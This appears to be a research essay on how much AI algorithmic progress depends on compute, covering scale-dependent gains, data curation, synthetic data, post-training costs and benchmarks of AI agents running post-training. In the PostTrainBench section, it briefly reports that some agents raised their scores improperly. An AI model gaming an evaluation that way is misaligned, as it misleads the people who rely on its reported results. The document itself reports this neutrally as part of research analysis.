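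The first version of the paper extended these trends to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the level it assumed for notable models in 2025, and added the effects of smaller improvements. It projected that an LSTM would need 21,400 times as much compute to match the best methods. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the projected factor was only 155. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group that wrote the paper, attributes 91 percent of the gain at the 2025 level to two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a correction to how labs balance model size against training data. The paper's revised version stops at 2023 and estimates a total gain of 3,360 times by then, including a factor of 352 from the transformer.

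*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency had improved about 20,000-fold over the previous nine years. It credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of that progress on a logarithmic scale, leaving most of it to other discoveries. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new algorithms came from the transformer, whose advantage grew as labs trained bigger models.

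The direction of this finding is more reliable than its size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the projection extends the trend across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that, with the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 25 percent error in the difference between the two slopes could put the total gain for 2023 anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs far less than large transformers, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

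### Methods that look better in small tests

Small tests can exaggerate progress when researchers measure each improvement separately. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Going back to an older way of encoding word order, scaling the signals inside the network or transforming them between layers reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all the old components, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

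Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car no longer suits it. The test therefore overstates how much the new engine contributed. The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7.

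The overlap could greatly reduce the total gain for a lab with thousands of automated researchers, which would probably collect dozens of small improvements. Fifty gains of 10 percent would multiply to 117-fold if they didn't overlap. If they overlapped as much as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the real gain would be about 3-fold on the first measure and 40-fold on the second. The lab can avoid overestimating its progress by testing improvements together, but this won't recover the lost gains.

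Gains can also shrink as models grow. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits need a lot of compute. They tested five methods in two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

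| Method | Class | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
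| Sparse attention (compares fewer words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the gains of up to 3.5 as evidence that models could keep improving on frozen hardware. But the combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is unexpected if the improvements don't depend on scale. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the decline would continue. The decline may partly come from stopping every run after 50,000 steps, when the full-size model would need about 600,000, because a method that only speeds up early learning looks better in a short run.

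Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some ways of filtering training data may also lose their value as compute grows.

### Methods that look worse in small tests

By contrast, the methods in the bottom two rows of the table hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, so a lab testing only at 50 million parameters would have dropped them. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable improvements tend to be compute-dependent. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, wrote in his Epoch AI guest post that such improvements account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains.

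The experiments barely tested that claim. The two compute-dependent advances with the largest estimated gains are the transformer (20 to 50) and mixture-of-experts models (7 to 11), which use only part of their network for each word. Sanderson and colleagues took those figures from other papers. Every model they trained was a transformer, and they left out mixture-of-experts as unsuitable for such small models. The two compute-dependent methods they did test never beat the baseline at either size. One of them, multi-query attention, was also a strange choice for a test of training efficiency, since its purpose is to make a finished model more efficient to run. In the original paper, it made the part of the model that writes text about 12 times as fast.

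An improvement that grows with scale can still be visible at small scale. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its models already beat their rivals on translation with much less compute. A lab needs small tests to give a reliable sign of which method will work best at large scale, and the transformer gave one early. Small tests don't always give such a sign. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work on speech modeling in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

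The correction to how labs split compute between model size and training data is a better example of an improvement that small runs can hide. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that, as compute grew, labs should put most of it into larger models and comparatively little into more data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla recipe gives a gain of only a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

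A lab working at 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore have had little reason to suspect a mistake that would later waste most of the compute in its largest runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took so long partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and partly because exposing it required many expensive runs. Small models were probably one of the things that led Kaplan's team to make the mistake.

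### What it took to find past improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a sense of how large these experiments are. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and adds up the compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The chip-hours and costs below assume the same chip speed, utilization and price as the earlier training-run example.

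| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 44 | $90 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 110 | $210 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | 117,000 | $230,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP | 132,000 | $260,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP | 173,000 | $350,000 |

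Barnett then found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The conclusion depends on counting every innovation equally. A GPT-2-sized cap on compute would have allowed the transformer but ruled out the Chinchilla study, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and multi-head latent attention. According to Gundlach and colleagues, losing one major innovation could matter more than keeping ten minor ones. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median such innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Barnett thinks researchers used more compute at least partly because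 they had more, so the trend doesn't show that good ideas need bigger experiments each year.

His totals also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. Those tests can take more compute than the discovery. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check a technique called fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete gaps in text, compared with 6.6 × 10²² FLOP used in the paper that introduced it.

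Still, the costs are small for a leading lab. The $4.5 billion or so that OpenAI spent on work before its final training runs in 2024 would have paid for roughly 20,000 experiments as large as the Chinchilla study, if chips never sat idle. Josephson makes a similar point in reply to Davidson's argument that labs progressed well despite running fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips are small only compared with a frontier run, and that they probably give enough signal to identify promising compute-dependent methods. If he is right, a large lab could probably still find these methods without buying more chips, but a small team with eight chips would probably struggle to.

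### Why a fixed amount of compute could cut either way

Some methods give larger efficiency gains at larger scale, so a lab whose training runs stop growing stops collecting extra gains from methods it already has. A transformer that is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at a certain scale will stay 1,000 times as efficient at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models to illustrate how gains can depend on scale. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers does not grow, because that gain is assumed to stay at a factor of 2.

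Forethought calculates from the first version of the paper that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 if training compute grew as it did in reality, and every 13 months if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the slower gain comes from the switch to the transformer, which a lab can make only once. Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimate is that improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency 2.6-fold from 2017 to 2023, or about 17 percent a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a roughly 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, from everything but the transformer in this kind of research. Neither estimate includes better training data or post-training, where gains may have been much larger.

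Scale-dependence is a good reason to expect slower progress on a fixed stock of chips, but Forethought argues that it could also raise the estimate. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements worth finding, past progress is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at today's level, and there could be far more than at any earlier one. A software-only intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might use many methods that don't work at 10²⁷.

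The argument for slower progress has better evidence because it rests on measured trends, even though Gundlach and colleagues stretched them. The argument for faster progress relies on how little anyone knows about larger scales, which makes very fast progress harder to rule out but doesn't make it the most likely outcome. If a lab's supply of chips is fixed, the set of methods that suit its scale doesn't grow, so even a large set would eventually run out. Progress would then look like the one-time jump in the apple-picking model, though perhaps a very big one.

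Research may also require less judgment at larger scale. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because the gap between them is so wide. As compute grows, good ideas stand out more clearly from noise and from well-tuned older methods. A lab with fixed compute has to recognize good ideas while their gains are still small, which would put automated researchers at a disadvantage if their judgment keeps improving more slowly than their engineering.

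Mixture-of-experts may be more scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought cites two studies, one estimating its gain at 7 for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning may also work better at larger scales, but nobody has measured its gain cleanly across scales. If compute were scarce, labs would probably look harder for methods that suit small runs, as Barnett also expects.

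### What a lab with small runs would still find

Some improvements need no large training run. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalog used negligible compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation faster or spread it across more chips. These changes produce the same model, so researchers don't have to check whether it has become worse. Researchers may still need many chips for a short time. One method for splitting a model across chips needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s but used very little computation. A large lab short of chips could still set that much aside for an afternoon, but a small team could not.

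With small runs, a lab would also find modest improvements that help at every scale, as long as it tests them together at several sizes.

Testing at several sizes can also reveal some scale-dependent methods. For example, a new architecture might be only half as efficient as the current one at 10²⁰ FLOP, but become 2.4 times more efficient relative to it with each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer did against the LSTM. A lab that tested it only at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject it, but adding runs at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would show the disadvantage shrinking from about 12-fold to 5-fold to 2-fold, and would use only 11 percent more compute. If the trend held, the new architecture would be ahead by 10²¹ FLOP and about 40 times as efficient by 10²⁵.

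Gundlach and colleagues did this with little hardware. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a type Nvidia introduced in 2017, and were enough to detect the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer. They already knew which architectures to compare, whereas a lab looking for the next transformer would have to test many ideas that fail. But much of the work is careful tuning at every model size, which automated researchers could do in bulk. OpenAI also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. That is encouraging, although predicting how one recipe will scale is easier than comparing two recipes whose curves cross.

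Small runs would be least informative about methods that show no trend below a certain scale. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. In such a case a lab would have nothing to extrapolate, so it would need either a good theoretical reason to expect the method to work or a large run to test it. Small runs would also give poor estimates of how much a method will help, since a modest error in the slope of a trend can change the projected gain many times over.

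A lab would therefore still need larger runs to confirm its best candidates. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million, so OpenAI's preparatory budget for 2024 would have paid for about 200 of them if it had been spent on nothing else. Tens of thousands of smaller experiments could produce candidates for those runs. With abundant research labor, a lab would probably run out of budget for confirmation runs long before it ran out of candidates.

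## Data curation

A lab that has to rely on small trial runs would probably work on its training data early. Changing the data doesn't alter the model or the training method, so the lab can get a quick idea of whether a change helped by training a small model. But some curation steps take hundreds of times more compute per trial than others.

### Choosing which text to keep

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from private collections. The developers of the language model Beam started with 245 billion raw pages, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They wrote their own software to extract the text because public tools often damage mathematics and code. They then sorted the pages by subject and removed duplicates. They filtered each subject separately, first with simple rules and then with classifiers, which are small models that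 score pages for quality.

Removing duplicates mostly involves comparing text, and it helps because a model learns little from extra copies of the same page. About 80 percent of the text in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two widely used public datasets, is a near-duplicate of other text in the same dataset.

Filtering takes more judgment, because a filter raises average quality by throwing text away. Someone has to decide what counts as good text, then train models to check that decision. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on as many randomly chosen tokens. At the chip speed and price used earlier, training even a one-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 1,100 chip-hours and cost about $2,300.

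Labs can screen data filters with less compute. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a search that tested each quality criterion separately in runs of 42.8 billion tokens, combined the best criteria, and used larger runs only for the finished filter. The filters ranked in the same order in the small runs as in the larger ones.

A lab also has to choose how much text to take from each source or topic. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *AutoData*. Each agent wrote a program to pick 2.6 percent of ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset from Nvidia, based on features such as a document's length, topic and repetitiveness. Small models trained on a sample of the chosen text, and the agent used their scores to write a better program. Testing each program took four ten-minute training runs, each on one H100 chip, so a search through 200 programs took about 130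 chip-hours and cost less than $300.

The agents' programs beat three methods designed by humans, but models trained with those methods predicted unseen text worse than models trained on documents picked at random from ClimbMix, which Nvidia had already curated. Agents running three leading models wrote 1,200 programs, and the best of them improved on random picks by only 0.05 to 0.2 percent in models of up to 900 million parameters, and not at all at 1.3 billion. The earlier curation had helped much more, with the switch from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by 27 percent.

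Agents do better with data that has been curated less heavily. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for teaching a model to answer questions about images. Random choices gave an average score of 31.9, the best published method 33.3 and the best agent 33.7. Training on all the examples gave 37.1. The agent needed only ten attempts, and in longer sessions scores kept rising for up to 50. Most attempts adjusted a ratio or a cutoff, and the agents rarely tried a different kind of method until the instructions required them to adapt a published one.

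### Rewriting text

A lab can have a model rewrite poor text instead of discarding it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in trials that differed only in their data. For each trial, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and scored it on 12 benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
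| Low-quality web text | 8.8 |
| High-quality web text | 11.8 |
| Half high-quality text, half low-quality text rewritten as tutorials | 13.0 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Half high-quality text, half high-quality text rewritten as math problems | 15.3 |
| Half high-quality text, half general web text rewritten as tables | 17.2 |

The third row shows that adding rewritten poor text improved the model more than adding more good text. But the gains come partly from format, since questions and tables resemble the benchmarks. Models trained on text rewritten as tables improved greatly at reading comprehension but got worse at some tests of common sense.

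Each of these trials used far more compute than a trial in *AutoData*. Training the model took roughly 170 chip-hours at the same chip speed as before, and rewriting the text took from 190 chip-hours with a small model to more than 10,000. Niklaus and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered much more than the size of the rewriting model, and a one-billion-parameter model produced better training data than one with 27 billion parameters.

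That finding makes rewriting much cheaper. Rewriting enough web pages to produce 486 billion tokens took 14,700 chip-hours, or about $29,000. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model took about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* reports that the company, which curates data for AI developers, supplied more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens for one family of models. Ten trillion tokens would cost about $600,000 in chip time at the cheaper rate and about $18 million at the earlier project's rate. The higher figure is most of the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

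An AI system cannot replace the trial runs just by reading the rewritten text. One model in the study followed its instructions perfectly, while another finished only 68 percent of its solutions to math problems. Yet the second model's text gave better results, probably because it was less repetitive. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports that the quality of a rewriting model does not predict the quality of its text as training data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, using over 100,000 chip-hours, to compare natural and synthetic text properly.

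### Writing tasks and environments

Labs now also spend heavily on tasks for post-training. A task might be a hard question with a checkable answer, an expert's step-by-step demonstration, or a copy of a website where an agent can practice. Most of this spending goes to labor. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

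Automated researchers could do much of the writing, but the training runs that show which tasks help are part of post-training.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of algorithmic progress comes from better data. His best example is that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He credits this almost entirely to a larger dataset that fits the tested skills more closely. Llama 2 would probably still know more about subjects that aren't tested, such as obscure internet forums.

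Millidge wrote that he had no detailed evidence and was relying on experience. Anson Ho of Epoch AI found more support for the idea in 2026. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that gap, but synthetic data and distillation could explain part of it. Ho also thinks better data more easily explains why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data fully explains the estimates.

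Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a small version of this test. The test combined a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newer recipe gave 3.7.

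This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's claim, but there are several reasons not to apply its ratio to frontier models. The two gains overlap. Together they came to about 15-fold, whereas independent gains would have multiplied to 44-fold. The result also depends on the tests. One dataset that added scientific papers, code and legal text did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. Above all, each run used only about 11 chip-hours. Many model improvements exist to make very large runs possible, so they would show little benefit at that size.

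Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. This doesn't contradict Millidge, because their experiments measured how well models predict text, while better data mostly improves what models can do. Fogelson, a member of the team, has said that the paper does not claim that data makes up the remaining gap or explains improvements in capabilities.

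### Why filtering may matter less at larger scale

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give the strongest reason to doubt that gains from filtering last. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. Keeping only English pages left 28 percent of the text, and the full DCLM recipe left 2 percent. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often repeating the same data many times, and compared the best result each version could give regardless of compute.

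Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. A filter removes some useful text along with the bad, and a large model can learn from the useful text without much harm from the rest. Models even benefited from additional documents with their words shuffled.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows with the amount of available text. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat text selected by the standard RefinedWeb filter, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would win at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current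 pretraining runs, which they put near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The threshold is very uncertain, since the trend covers a 15-fold range of sample sizes and the estimate extends it another 24,000-fold. Synthetic data, which the experiments left out, might also raise the threshold by giving models more good text to learn from. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to affect a lab with today's chips. At the chip price used earlier, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $2 trillion. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important when compute is scarce.

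Their result is a weaker objection for a lab that can't get more chips, because the benefit of a good filter stops shrinking if training runs stop growing. The lab still shouldn't rely on small runs alone to decide how strict its filter should be, because small models benefit from stricter filters than large ones do. DCLM's filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens, too few for a trillion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla recipe. Rewriting could help by making use of text that a strict filter would discard.

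### Whether good data can run out

Most of the public datasets behind the 12-fold gain were selected from the same web archive, which limits how much better the selection can get. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that past data improvements look like work automated researchers could do by testing many options. They could therefore find the remaining gains quickly, but would also run out of them sooner.

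The supply of new tasks isn't fixed in this way. Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments might get around the compute limit and perhaps even sustain a software-only intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how far this could go.

Forethought argued in 2026 that data would slow such an explosion, but that progress would still accelerate. So far, getting better data has mostly meant finding or buying the best human work. Once AI passes that level, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be faster than the first. Models learned existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations, but new techniques won't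 come with these, so AI would have to write them. Forethought would be surprised if these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Forethought thinks, with good reason, that data can improve beyond the human level, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An expert can build a task that no human can complete, and a model that learns to complete it produces better examples than any human has. But the argument that progress would still accelerate depends on the slowdown staying the same at each step. The slowdown could grow if the remaining skills are increasingly hard to check, as good research judgment already is. Forethought also grants that its forecasts were too aggressive if much past software progress came from data improvements that will be harder to repeat.

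For a lab with a fixed stock of chips, the larger problem is that AIs must think at length to produce examples better than human work, and that thinking uses a lot of inference compute.

Choosing training text probably needs the least compute of the work described here, but it also has the least room for improvement at a lab whose data is already good. If automated researchers found another 12-fold gain, as much as public datasets achieved between 2019 and 2025, it would equal roughly one year of recent progress, since effective training compute is growing about tenfold a year. Rewriting text has more room for improvement, but its gains are less certain in large models, and each test takes hundreds of chip-hours. Writing new tasks probably has the most room, and how much a lab with fixed compute can gain from them depends mainly on how efficiently its models learn from each task.

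## Post-training

Models learn from those tasks during post-training. Some post-training needs little compute, but the reinforcement learning that produces the strongest reasoning models can use as much as pretraining. People often call post-training compute-light because each trial starts from a finished base model.

### How each method works

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) names three main methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Labs also use distillation.

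In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers until it tends to write similar ones. The calculation is the same as in pretraining but uses far less text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At the chip speed used earlier, one pass through 20,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about half a chip-hour for a four-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model would need about 130 chip-hours, or less than $300 of compute.

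Preference tuning teaches qualities that have no single right answer, such as a helpful tone. People or an AI model compare several answers to the same prompt. In the original version, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and the main model then trains to write answers that the second model scores highly. A simpler version, direct preference optimization, trains the main model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the second model. Labs now often repeat the process over many rounds with newly written answers, so the cost includes writing and judging the answers as well as training on them.

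Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and code. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program checks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Most of the extra compute goes into the attempts. If a model makes 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens at each of 10,000 problems, it writes 800 million tokens, 40 times as many as in the fine-tuning example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six more, so one pass with a trillion-parameter model would take about 7,000 chip-hours and cost $14,000. Each later pass needs new attempts, because training has changed the model.

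Distillation usually takes little compute because the training step is ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 of chip time, and the resulting model was very good at competition math. But the model they started from was already well tuned. A leading lab, with no stronger model to copy, could use distillation only to make smaller versions of its own best model.

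### What reinforcement learning takes at the frontier

DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, which it valued at $294,000. That was about 5 percent of the 2.8 million chip-hours it had used to train V3. On these figures, reinforcement learning seems to need little compute compared with training the original model.

Other companies have used far more. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at "pretraining scale". Companies have a good reason to do this. Lambert reproduces OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, which show accuracy on a hard math contest rising with training compute. He said in November 2026 that complete, frontier-level post-training was quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, much as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks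 outside groups could still solve this, but only with a lot of funding.

OpenAI's preparatory budget for 2024 would have paid for about 15,000 reinforcement learning projects the size of R1's, or about 200 pretraining runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a lab with a fixed stock of chips can learn what it needs from runs like DeepSeek's, it has room for many reinforcement learning experiments. If it needs runs at pretraining scale, reinforcement learning research is as compute-heavy as any research the lab does.

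### Whether small runs predict large ones

Reinforcement learning can fail completely in a small model. Forethought points out that a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, since no attempt is better than the group's average. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that solves it 10 percent of the time will succeed at least once in about 81 percent of groups. That share falls to 15 percent if the model's success rate is 1 percent, and to under 2 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

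A method that works well in a large model could therefore show no benefit in a small one. Several studies that Forethought draws on found that small models, even when they do learn, stop improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is probably scale-dependent but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

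An experiment to settle the question would be hard to design. Much of the value of reinforcement learning probably depends on how well a model's new skills carry over to unfamiliar problems, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. Labs also do reinforcement learning last, after making many choices about data and pretraining, any of which could change the experiment's result.

Forecasting a long run from a short one is more promising. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows during reinforcement learning. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve, which they used to predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 chip-hours. With such forecasts, a lab could stop weak runs early. But predicting how one run will continue is easier than using a small model to learn which method will work best in a large model.

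Small-scale reinforcement learning works on some narrow tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write machine learning programs, with rewards from an automatic grader. The small model got the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks in a comparison that included agents running GPT-4o for 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because its score was the best of 128 samples it produced after training.

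### Ten hours on one chip

AI agents can already run simple post-training projects from start to finish. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no training data or starter code. Each agent had 28 projects, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks. For the human comparison, they used the tuned version of each model that its developer had released.

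The table shows scores averaged over the four models. The third column is for the base models with no extra training, but with a few worked examples in the prompt. The fourth is for the best agent in the paper's original results, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Best agent | Developers' tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
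| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench, easy questions) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

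The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own tuning gained fewer points, so it measures how much of the developers' improvement an agent matched. Opus 4.6 matched about 36 percent.

Most of that gain was easy to get. A base model often knows an answer but writes it in the wrong format, and putting a few examples in the prompt fixes much of the problem without any training. With those examples, the base model beat the models Opus 4.6 trained on four of the seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6's models still averaged about five points higher, entirely because of tool use, where examples barely helped. Rank and colleagues expect agents to get from 7.5 percent to around 30 percent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Beating the developers' models would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

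On a few narrow targets, agents beat the developers. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on tool use, against 67 percent for Google's own tuned version. Another agent-trained model, based on SmolLM3-3B, scored 91 percent, against 84 percent for the developers' version. Each result took at most ten chip-hours, while official post-training takes thousands. But the developers were trying to make a model that is good at many things. Some agents in the study also raised their scores improperly.

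More chip time would not have helped most of the agents much. They reached 10 to 12 percent after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for all ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour.

In one project, Opus 4.5 tried to teach Gemma-3-4B to write code by training it on 203,000 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, with only 38 percent of its steps done. The agent then tried 20,000 examples, which gave a score of 28.7 percent, and two passes over 30,000 examples, which gave 37.3 percent. Timing the first run for a few minutes would have saved more than half of the budget.

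The projects used little compute relative to labor. Chip time for all 28 cost up to $840, and inference for the agent, Opus 4.6, cost $600 to $750, which was more than 40 percent of the combined cost. In the *Athanor* post-training campaign, inference was only 9 percent.

### What agents do when they can choose the method

Every agent in *PostTrainBench* relied on supervised fine-tuning. Agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training program for one project, but the versions differed mostly in data and settings. Only agents running Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only after a round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in a third of its projects and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent.

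That may have been a sensible choice for ten hours on one chip, so it doesn't show whether agents could do reinforcement learning if they had to. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. Their six tasks range from training on fixed data, with a rule that scores each answer, to training in which the model learns from the results of its actions in an environment. They tried five agent systems and six underlying AI models.

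The best result was on ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household chores. One agent, which was supposed to use reinforcement learning, raised the trained model's score from about 6 to 93 by starting with supervised fine-tuning and then using GRPO on new attempts at the game. Fine-tuning first makes sense if a model can't learn by reinforcement until it sometimes succeeds. On DeepSearchQA, another interactive task, the gain was 2.75 points, which was within the noise.

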